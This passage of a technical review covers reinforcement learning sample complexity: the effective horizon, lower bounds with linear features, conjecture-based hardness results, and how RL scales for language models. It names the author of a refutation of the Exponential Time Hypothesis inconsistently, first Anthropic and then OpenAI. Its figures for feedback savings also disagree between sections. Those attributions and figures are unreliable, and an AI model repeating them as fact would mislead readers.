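Calculating an effective horizon requires a complete table of the problem, and researchers didn't know the number of states in most benchmarks. Laidlaw and colleagues wrote a program that enumerated them. Their dataset, BRIDGE, contains 155 deterministic problems: 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen benchmark and 33 MiniGrid mazes. The problems have from tens to tens of millions of states, 3 to 18 actions and horizons of 10 to 200 steps. Laidlaw and colleagues shortened some of the horizons to keep the tables manageable.

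Laidlaw and colleagues trained PPO and DQN on every problem for five million transitions. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 problems, DQN in 117, and at least one of them in 119. They also checked whether an agent would be optimal if it always took the action with the highest average total reward under random play.

| | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on random-play averages is optimal | 80 | 24 |
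| It is not optimal | 15 | 36 |

In 104 of the 155 problems, it is optimal to choose the action with the highest average return when all later actions are random. This is surprising, since random play is usually far from optimal. PPO solved 77 per cent of these 104 problems and 29 per cent of the other 51.

The next table compares the effective horizon with older bounds. The correlation measures how closely the predicted ranking of problems by samples needed matches the actual ranking, for the problems PPO solved. The typical error is the median factor by which the predicted number of samples differed from the actual number. The last two columns give the share of problems where the bound correctly predicted whether the algorithm would succeed.

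| Predictor | Correlation (PPO) | Typical error (PPO) | Success predicted, PPO | Success predicted, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound | 0.24 | 72 billion | 63% | 76% |
| States × actions × horizon | 0.26 | 20 | 67% | 77% |
| Planning window that ignores later rewards | 0.69 | 110,000 | 75% | 85% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 31 | 86% | 86% |

For PPO, the effective horizon is clearly the best of these bounds. Its advantage for DQN is modest, because always predicting success would be right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for PPO. The planning window also does almost as well for DQN. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the cut-off between "easy" and "hard" that gave each bound its best score on these same problems, which inflates all the scores.

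Laidlaw and colleagues also tested reward shaping, which adds small rewards for progress. On 77 shaped versions of the mazes, they compared the predicted and actual changes in the amount of training needed. The effective horizon's predictions had a correlation of 0.48 with the actual changes for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, while the planning window's had correlations of 0.20 and 0.70. They describe the effective horizon as accurate here, but these results are mixed.

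Nobody can compute the effective horizon of a new, large problem, because that takes the problem's full table. The effective horizon also does not account for generalisation, the ability to apply what worked in one state to similar states. BRIDGE is a sample of benchmarks, which researchers tend to choose because learning on them is neither trivial nor hopeless. PPO or DQN solved 77 per cent of the benchmarks in BRIDGE, but the share could be quite different among the tasks people would like to automate.

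### Later tests

Deterministic problems are a special case. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) covers problems with randomness and replaces GORP with a learner called SQIRL. SQIRL acts at random, trains a network to estimate the average total reward that follows each action, and improves the estimates with a few rounds of fitted Q-iteration.

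In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, PPO solved 98 environments, DQN 78, SQIRL 77 and GORP 29. GORP does badly because it memorises one sequence of actions, which can fail when the same actions lead to different states. SQIRL solved almost as many environments as DQN, which is good evidence that random exploration and a little lookahead explain much of DQN's success. But PPO solved 21 more environments than SQIRL, so these two factors probably don't explain all of PPO's success.

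A more indirect test comes from *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025), which studies policies obtained by conditioning a sequence model on success. Such a policy is incoherent if its choices are based on later actions that differ from those it will actually take. Across 140 random problems with at most 122 states, incoherence rose with the estimated effective horizon. Results on such small problems are weak evidence about large networks on large tasks.

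*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that choosing the action with the highest average reward under random play is always optimal in deterministic, tree-shaped tasks with a reward of 1 or 0 at the end. Random play sometimes succeeds after an action that leaves success possible and never succeeds after one that doesn't, so the action with the highest average keeps success possible whenever any action does. The paper treats mathematical reasoning by language models as a task of this kind.

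But the password task also belongs to this class, and at long horizons its averages barely differ. The averages are therefore useful only if the learner can measure the differences between them, which depends on how often its starting policy succeeds by luck. A pretrained policy may succeed far more often than random play.

### Would good features rescue learning?

If the trouble is that the learner has no idea which states are promising, a good description of the states might help. Suppose that a designer or a pretrained network supplies d numbers, called features, for each state and action. The optimal Q-function is linear in these features if

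Q(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + … + θ_dφ_d(s, a)

where the φs are the known features and the θs are unknown weights. In ordinary regression, about d examples would be enough to find the weights.

In 2019, Simon Du and colleagues showed that this fails in reinforcement learning if the formula is only approximately right. Their hard case is again the hidden password. They give each pair of state and action a random list of d numbers, scaled to length 1. If d is large enough, any two of these lists are almost perpendicular, so multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products gives nearly zero. The weights for each step are the list that belongs to the correct pair at that step. The formula then returns 1 for the correct pair and nearly 0 for every other, which is the optimal Q-function with a small error.

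For a password of 50 binary choices, about 14,000 features are enough to keep the error below 0.1 everywhere. But the features are the same for every possible password and only the weights differ, so the learner can't use the features to work out which password is correct. It still needs on the order of 2^50 tries. A perfect simulator doesn't help either, because the learner already knows the transitions and every failed try gives a reward of 0.

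Requiring the Q-functions to be exactly linear in a small set of features rules this construction out. At the last choice, each password has its own Q-function, which is 1 for a single state-action pair and 0 for all others. No linear combination of the other passwords' Q-functions can reproduce it, so fitting all 2^50 passwords exactly takes at least 2^50 features.

In 2021, Gellért Weisz and colleagues constructed problems on which every planner needs exponentially many simulator calls, even though the optimal Q-function is exactly linear. The problems have a great many actions, and the rewards that would reveal the linear function's weights are random with exponentially small averages, so any feasible number of samples contains only zeros. The differences between good and bad actions are also exponentially small.

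Yuanhao Wang and colleagues showed in the same year that learning by playing whole attempts can take exponentially many attempts even when the best action is much better than the rest. In their problems, the agent could learn the weights at the final step, but it has a fixed chance of falling into a dead end at every step, so it almost never gets that far. It could also guess the right action, but there are exponentially many to choose from. With a simulator, the learner can start at the final step and find the weights from a modest number of samples, so this lower bound no longer applies.

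Unlike Pinon's bound, the bounds of Du, Weisz and Wang apply to every algorithm, including goal-reaching methods and solvers, because the observations contain too little information.

*The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets* (2026) studies learners that can start an attempt from states drawn from a chosen distribution. It cites an earlier proof that even these learners can need a number of samples exponential in H if their set of candidate policies isn't guaranteed to contain an optimal one.

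### Conditions that make learning cheap

Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, credit Wen and Van Roy with showing that an exactly linear problem can be solved in time of order d × H if both its transitions and its rewards are deterministic.

A simple learner shows why. It keeps a list of feature vectors whose values it knows. If (1, 0) has value 3 and (0, 1) has value 5, then (2, 1) must have value 2 × 3 + 5 = 11, so the learner knows that value too. A value is undetermined if the learner can't calculate it from its list in this way. The learner then does the following:

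1. In each state, it takes an action with an undetermined value if there is one. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest value.
2. After the attempt, it finds the last step at which it took an undetermined action. It knew all the values in the states after that, so its later actions were optimal. The reward it collected from that step onwards is therefore exactly the Q-value of that action.
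3. It adds the action's features and this value to its list.

Each new entry is linearly independent of the earlier ones, and because an entry has d numbers, there can be at most d of them. So the learner takes an undetermined action in at most d attempts, and every other attempt is optimal. With 20 features and 50 steps per attempt, at most 20 attempts are imperfect. They contain at most 1,000 transitions, although there are 2^50 sequences of actions.

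The argument relies on every part of the assumption. With random rewards, one attempt no longer gives the exact value, and with approximate features, the learner can be wrong about values it treats as known. A trained network's features are approximate at best, so this result is more useful for explaining why learning can be efficient than for predicting when it will be.

Another condition is that the value function of every policy, not just the optimal one, is linear in the features. Karimi and Tan (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability*, note that efficient computation is then possible with a simulator. The condition also helps when the learner has only recorded data. According to *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025), evaluating a policy from data with good coverage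 can take exponentially many samples in the horizon H if only that policy's values are linear, but polynomially many are enough if all policies have linear values and the data consist of whole trajectories. A third condition is that the transition probabilities are linear in known features.

### Hardness that rests on unproved conjectures

Some exactly linear problems need few samples but seem to need a lot of computation. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2022), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning*, turned a satisfiability puzzle with at most one solution into such a problem. Each state is an assignment of true or false to every variable. The agent sees a clause that the assignment violates and chooses one of its three variables to flip. At least one of the three flips brings the assignment closer to the solution, since the solution satisfies the clause. The agent gets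 a large reward if it reaches the solution. If it runs out of time, it gets a reward with a probability so small that a polynomial-time learner almost surely never sees one.

An agent that plays this game well has solved the puzzle, so no polynomial-time algorithm can learn linear problems of this kind unless NP = RP. That would mean randomised programs could solve satisfiability in polynomial time, which few complexity theorists believe. The result holds even with deterministic transitions and only two actions.

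To find out how much more than polynomial time these problems take, Kane and colleagues needed a stronger assumption, the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis. It says that for some constant c > 0, no randomised algorithm solves 3-SAT (satisfiability with three variables per clause) with v variables in time 2^(cv). In October 2026, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It also refutes the randomised version, because its algorithm is deterministic, and a deterministic algorithm is a randomised one that uses no randomness.

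Karimi and Tan's results need sorting in the same way. They assume linear values for a chosen set of policies, a condition between assuming them for only the optimal policy and assuming them for every policy. In one version, the set contains greedy policies, which take the action with the highest weighted score. In the other, it contains softmax policies, which choose actions at random but are more likely to pick those with high scores.

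| Result | Assumption | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Kane and colleagues, 2022: no polynomial-time algorithm | NP ≠ RP | stands |
| Kane and colleagues, 2022: time above d^(log d / log log d), roughly | randomised hypothesis | lost its support |
| Kane and colleagues, 2023: time exponential in the fourth root of d or H, whichever is smaller | randomised hypothesis | lost its support |
| Kane and colleagues, 2023: time exponential in √H, with very many features | randomised hypothesis | lost its support |
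| Karimi and Tan: no polynomial-time algorithm for greedy policies | P ≠ NP | stands |
| Karimi and Tan: time exponential in the cube root of d for softmax policies | randomised hypothesis | lost its support |

If 3-SAT turned out to have a fast algorithm, the bounds that assume otherwise would lose their support but could still be true, because their proofs show only that a fast learner would give a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, not the reverse. The sample bounds of Du, Weisz and Wang, and Pinon's theorem, don't rely on that assumption.

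A weaker hypothesis would probably restore most of what the table lost. The table's second result needs only the assumption that puzzles with at most one solution take longer than 2^(v / log v), up to a constant in the exponent. OpenAI's algorithm doesn't contradict that assumption, because the running time that Computational Complexity gives for it has a larger exponent, v × log log v / √(log v). In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch suggests a much more cautious replacement, that for some c between 0 and 1 no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^c). A randomised version would still make the 2023 and 2025 problems exponentially hard, with a smaller power of d or H in the exponent.

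The refutation also does not give practitioners a faster way to solve these learning problems. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the version of OpenAI's algorithm with the best bound is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that large.

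## What do the limits imply for scaling up reinforcement learning?

The usual response to a hard learning problem is more attempts, larger networks and longer training. How much these help depends mostly on how often the agent succeeds at the start.

### What ten times more attempts buys

Suppose a task has L critical steps, the policy gets each one right with probability q, and a single mistake spoils the attempt. The policy then succeeds with probability q^L, as with the joined puzzles. With ten times as many attempts, an agent can expect the same number of successes on a task that is log 10 / log(1/q) steps longer, whatever the original length.

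| Chance of getting one step right (q) | Success rate on 50 steps | Longest task with one expected success in a million attempts | Extra steps from ten times more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 1 in 10^15 | 20 steps | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 131 steps | 22 |
| 0.99 | 61% | 1,375 steps | 229 |

More attempts therefore help least when the policy is worst, and improving the policy helps far more. On a task of 50 steps, raising the per-step success probability q from 0.5 to 0.6 multiplies the success rate by about 9,100. In Pinon's hard problems, a black-box dynamics method stays in the first row until it opens the lock by luck, because nothing it receives before then can raise q.

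The formula is crude. Agents can often repair a mistake, and most tasks have more than one good route, so L is usually much smaller than the number of actions. The effective horizon is a more careful measure of the same difficulty.

### Scale without pretraining

Scaling up can work well for methods in Pinon's class. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained a simple actor-critic method on two games, Starpilot and Craftax, with no pretraining. Their largest Craftax run scored 54.0 per cent, compared with 20.6 per cent for the best earlier published result. It also used 135 billion frames of experience, against 4 billion for the earlier agent, so the higher score does not show that the method is more efficient.

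Zheng and colleagues wanted to predict such results from small runs. Average reward rises too unevenly to be a good guide, so they used a version of the Elo rating from chess. Two agents play the same set of levels, and the one with the higher total reward on a level wins it. In Craftax, each tenfold increase in computation added about 224 rating points, which corresponds to beating the smaller agent on 78 per cent of levels. The scaling law they fitted predicted ratings well at ten times the computation used to fit it. At a hundred times, ratings in both games were about 80 points below the prediction, a shortfall of roughly a third of the predicted gain from a tenfold increase.

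Zheng and colleagues also found a period of training in Craftax when a smaller network outperformed a larger one. The agent had learned to fight enemies, then stopped fighting as it learned to enter the dungeon, which gives more reward. Swapping one skill for another needs no extra capacity, so the smaller network benefited from seeing more data for the same computation. They take this as evidence against a single scaling law for all environments.

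Craftax rewards many achievements separately, so it lacks the single yes-or-no reward that helps make Pinon's problems hard. For example, an agent can learn to fight before it reaches the dungeon.

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, studied tasks without such intermediate rewards. They used offline learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed dataset, and increased the dataset size from the usual one million transitions to as many as one billion. The four simulated robot tasks were rearranging many cubes, solving two versions of a button puzzle, and steering a humanoid through a giant maze. None of four standard methods solved all the tasks even with a billion transitions, and all four failed completely on the cubes. Making the networks up to 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters, helped on some tasks but not on the cubes.

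A lack of information probably doesn't explain these failures, because the same methods solved versions with fewer objects using data from the same scripted behaviour. Park and colleagues attribute the failures to the horizon, and they tested this on a combination lock they designed, with H states in a row. The right action moves the agent forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The dataset covered every state and action evenly, so the agent didn't have to explore.

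In standard Q-learning on a lock with 4,096 states, an error near the goal can pass through thousands of estimates before it reaches the start. N-step learning adds up the rewards of several steps before it uses an estimate, so with 64 steps at a time, the error passes through only 64 estimates on the same lock. Both versions matched their own targets about equally well, but the one-step version ended up much further from the true values and failed sooner as the lock grew longer. Larger networks and lower learning rates made little difference.

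On the robot tasks, n-step learning helped in several cases, as did splitting the policy into one part that chooses a nearby subgoal and another that reaches it. SHARSA, which shortens the horizon in both ways, was the only method to make real progress on all four tasks, though it did not master all of them. Contrastive RL, the goal-reaching method that gained much from very deep networks, did comparatively well in the maze but failed on the cubes.

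Park and colleagues show that errors can build up over a long horizon even when the data contain plenty of usable information about the right actions. This limit differs from Pinon's, which applies when the data contain no such information.

### What a pretrained model brings

Language models are first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text, and then trained with reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI used more than ten times as much computation for reinforcement learning on o3 as on its predecessor, o1.

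A common method for this stage is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, and each gets a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The update makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25, before rescaling.

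The symmetry condition in Pinon's theorem assumes that the learner starts without prior knowledge and learns only from the problem at hand. Pinon distinguishes this from learning that also draws on other tasks or data, as pretraining clearly does. A pretrained model can start with a q of 0.99 on familiar steps and can often interpret a final state it has never seen. The exponential bound therefore doesn't apply to it, but it may still learn slowly.

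Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, proved a limit that does depend on the starting model. They define a coverage coefficient as the largest ratio, across possible answers, of the probability under the best policy to the probability under the starting model. The best policy is the one that scores highest after a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting model.

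If the best policy solves a 50-step task almost every time, and the starting model gets each step right with probability q, the coefficient is about q^(−50), which is 194 for q = 0.9 and 10^15 for q = 0.5.

Foster and colleagues consider algorithms that can use the model only by drawing answers from it. Unless such an algorithm has a constant fraction of all possible answers graded, the number of answers it must draw is at least roughly the coverage coefficient, up to a cap that grows exponentially with 1/β. In their proof, only one answer is good. The algorithm can draw from the starting model until it finds that answer, or it can search through settings of the model's parameters, which takes time exponential in the number of parameters.

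Good coverage is necessary to limit computation, but not to limit the number of answers that must be graded. SpannerSampling, an algorithm by Foster and colleagues, draws many answers but requests grades only for those that differ enough from the ones already graded. The number of graded answers is polynomial and doesn't depend on coverage.

Under an extra assumption, only the coverage of single tokens matters, not the coverage of whole answers. In the example, the relevant ratio falls to about 1/q per step, or 2 when q is 0.5. The learner must also be able to return to the middle of an answer and continue differently. The password task has a ratio of 2 at every step and still takes about 2^L tries, so the extra assumption must exclude it. The theory also covers only a simple type of model, roughly a network in which training updates just the last layer.

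### How pretraining and reinforcement learning divide the work

Chess puzzles are a good test of how much the starting model matters in practice. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained language models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then trained them on puzzles with GRPO. The reward was 1 only if every move of the solution was right, as in the password task.

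Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, a model's error at the end of pretraining predicted its puzzle score after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99 in absolute value. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster during reinforcement learning. The same pattern held for a language model with 1 billion parameters trained on mathematical text.

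For the model with 20 million parameters, the best share of the budget for reinforcement learning rose from 5 per cent to 32 per cent as the total budget grew. Starting reinforcement learning early, from a weakly pretrained model, gave little benefit.

Reinforcement learning improved the models' first answers but often did not improve the best of their 16 answers. On easy puzzles, it mainly reinforced moves the models already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that had started below 5 per cent, but it also made wrong moves more likely. Solutions longer than five moves remained difficult.

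Khatri and colleagues found a ceiling for each model. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) on mathematics and coding problems, and fitted the results with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the computation spent, R₀ the starting success rate, A the ceiling on the success rate, C_mid the computation needed for half the possible gain, and B the steepness of the curve. With B = 2, close to the value for their best recipe, a run reaches 90 per cent of its possible gain at three times C_mid and 99 per cent at ten times, after which more computation adds almost nothing. For a model with 8 billion parameters, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000.

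The performance ceiling is specific to the model, training recipe and set of problems. A larger model outperformed the smaller one with a sixth of the computation for reinforcement learning. Allowing longer answers also raised the ceiling, although learning was slower at first.

### When the starting model never succeeds

GRPO learns only from differences in reward between answers in the same group. If every answer is wrong, every reward is 0, the average is 0, and the update is 0. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 training steps because the task was too hard for the model.

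If a model trains on only one problem and solves it with probability p, the policy can't change until the first success, which takes 1/p attempts on average. Doubling the group size halves the number of rounds but not the number of attempts.

A few failed attempts don't show how small a model's success rate p is. *POPE* (2026) calls a problem hard for a model if its success rate is close to zero even over many attempts, and tests this with up to 128. But failing all 128 attempts is consistent with any p up to about 2.3 per cent. If p is 1 per cent, one success takes about 100 attempts on average, but if p is 10^−12, it takes about 10^12, which is beyond any realistic budget.

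When p is small but not negligible, more attempts per problem help. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours to study how to divide a fixed number of attempts among problems. The best group size, meaning the number of attempts per problem, grew with the budget up to a point, but groups of 2,048 were no better than groups of 512. Large groups helped on hard problems, which the starting model solved at most one time in 16, by finding rare successes. On easy problems, they made the model more consistent.

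Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested a graph search task that the starting model never solved. Denser rewards, bonuses for diverse answers and better ways of assigning credit all failed. Adding easier problems to the training set worked, with no change to the algorithm. The arithmetic above may explain why: an easier problem has fewer critical steps, so the model sometimes solves it, and what it learns can raise q on the steps that the hard problem shares. Adding easier problems shouldn't help if they share no steps with the hard one.

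Partial credit has worked elsewhere. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a study of programming tasks, replaced the all-or-nothing reward with the share of tests that a program passed. After this warm-up moved the model out of the region where every reward was zero, training switched back to the strict reward. The model still solved fewer than 1 per cent of the problems for about 450 more steps before it improved. Partial credit is probably more useful for programs because a program that passes some tests often contains correct parts.

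### Feedback richer than one number

In Pinon's hard problems, the final state of one failed attempt reveals the whole password, while its reward reveals almost nothing. Richer feedback is meant to make ordinary training more like learning from the final state.

The simplest form is a reward for each step. If q is 0.5, an agent that keeps the steps marked right and guesses the others again completes a 50-step task in about seven attempts on average, instead of 10^15. Marking the steps can itself take computation, and *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) includes the computation used by models that score intermediate reasoning in its budget. The estimate of seven attempts also assumes that the marks are correct.

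Another form uses written feedback, such as error messages. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, turned it into a signal for every token:

1. The model writes a program.
2. The environment returns a message, for example that line 73 divided by zero.
3. The same model reads the problem and the message, and recomputes the probability of each token in its original program.
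4. Training moves the model's original probabilities towards the recomputed ones.

Tokens that look less likely after the message are probably the mistakes, so even an attempt with a reward of 0 produces an update. The method solved 48.8 per cent of a set of competitive programming problems, compared with 41.2 per cent for an improved GRPO, and matched GRPO's final result with a quarter as many generated answers. It wasn't better on every task, and on biology questions, for instance, GRPO was ahead after five hours of training.

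Hübotter and colleagues also tested their method on very hard problems, one at a time. The starting model had less than a 3 per cent chance of solving each problem in 64 attempts. Their method found solutions with a third of the attempts that repeated sampling needed. By the formula above, a threefold saving allows the same number of attempts to cover a task about ten steps longer at q = 0.9, but fewer than two steps longer at q = 0.5. If the saving came from a higher q, it should grow with the length of the task, which would matter much more. The experiment didn't vary the length, so we can't tell whether the saving grows.

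*GEPA* (2025) uses written feedback to rewrite a model's instructions without changing its parameters. It used up to 35 times fewer attempts than GRPO, and its results were 6 per cent better on average across six tasks. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) proposes letting the model correct its answer after a critique, then training it to give the corrected answer on the first attempt.

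Relabelling failures is the technique most similar to Pinon's goal-reaching method. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to robots that follow written instructions. A robot told to put a green container in a bowl might put a roll of tape there instead. A separate model uses the video to write an instruction that the attempt did satisfy, and a second query checks which attempts in the group satisfied it. The robot's policy then trains on both the original and the new instruction.

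On simulated tasks, this reached GRPO's final performance with about a fifth of the attempts. GRPO could use only 20 to 40 per cent of its groups, because rewards in the others were nearly uniform. Relabelling made 70 to 80 per cent usable. On a real robot arm, success rose from 0 to 56 per cent within 160 attempts, compared with 22 per cent for GRPO. Relabelling also outperformed a learned reward for progress towards the original instruction, which helps little when the robot rarely makes progress. *AgentHER* (2026) describes a similar procedure for language agents, in which two model judges must agree that a failed run succeeds at its new goal.

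These savings are all factors of 3 to 35, far smaller than the exponential gap in the theorem. This is partly because researchers can calculate a ratio of attempts only for tasks that the weaker method eventually solves, so the comparisons leave out the tasks where the gap would be widest.

### How much can experience teach?

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predict that a new generation of agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from experience instead of human data. David Silver led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton helped found the field. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* connects the prediction with Sutton's 2019 "bitter lesson" essay, in which he argued that general methods that use a lot of computation eventually beat methods built on human insight.

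AlphaZero is the best evidence for scaling up reinforcement learning, since it became stronger than its predecessors without training on human games. But in self-play, a beginner faces an opponent of equal skill, so it wins about half its decisive games and the results are informative from the start of training. Tasks such as opening a locked door or proving a theorem don't get easier when the learner is a beginner, so it may fail at nearly every attempt and learn little.

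Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues against relying on this kind of scaling. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that reinforcement learning reduces what a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000 compared with pretraining. A yes-or-no result carries at most one bit of information, and only when success and failure are equally likely. At a success rate of 1 per cent, it carries about 0.08 bits on average, however many tokens the attempt took.

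*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* by Ord estimates from published benchmark results that using 10,000 times more computation for reinforcement learning gives about the same gain as letting a trained model use 100 times more computation on each answer. A step such as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining, which other researchers equate with about 1,000 times more computation per answer. By Ord's ratio, achieving the same gain through reinforcement learning would take about a million times more reinforcement learning computation.

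Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on scaling reinforcement learning are thin, and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. The first point seems fair, since the million-fold figure multiplies several rough estimates, including one drawn from two OpenAI models. Ord's count of bits is sounder, but the limit applies only to training on a single result per attempt. Error messages and relabelled failures provide more bits. A bit about the model's own mistake may also be more useful than a bit about the next word of a web page.

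The large gains so far also came from a low base, as Ord says. Khatri and colleagues put the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at 3.75 per cent of its pretraining computation. The best share in the chess experiments was several times higher, which suggests that the share had room to grow, if language models resemble chess models in this respect.

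As of late 2026, language models trained partly by reinforcement learning complete long programming jobs. This is evidence against the view that outcome rewards teach almost nothing, but it doesn't contradict the exponential limits. A policy that finishes a job with 1,000 critical steps half the time needs a q of about 0.9993, or the ability to notice and repair its mistakes. Pretraining supplies much of that reliability, so reinforcement learning has frequent successes to learn from. The length of the tasks that models complete is therefore weak evidence about tasks on which their initial success rate is near zero.

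### Consequences for design

Some recommendations follow from proofs, within the assumptions of each:

- **Keep the final state as an input to training.** Pinon's theorem shows how much a learner can lose by using it only as a score, at least on tasks that resemble the lock.
- **Run a goal-reaching method as a fallback.** Pinon's corollary keeps the extra cost polynomial.
- **Measure the starting success rate before setting a budget.** On a problem that trains alone with outcome rewards, learning takes about 1/p attempts to begin.
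- **Generate many answers and grade few when grading is expensive.** Foster and colleagues prove that this can work for their simple type of model, provided that its coverage is good.

Others rest on experiments and could fail in a new setting:

- **Mix in easier problems when the reward stays at zero.** Prakash and Buvanesh show this on one task, and it should depend on shared steps.
- **Store error messages and failed attempts, and train on them.** The measured savings are mostly between threefold and fivefold.
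- **Shorten the chain of value estimates.** The gains from n-step learning and subgoals come from simulated robots with very large datasets.
- **Pretrain well first, and give reinforcement learning a larger share as the budget grows.** The best evidence comes from small chess models.
- **Predict a long run from its early part, but not too far ahead.** Khatri and colleagues predicted twice the computation accurately, while Zheng and colleagues overestimated the results at a hundred times.
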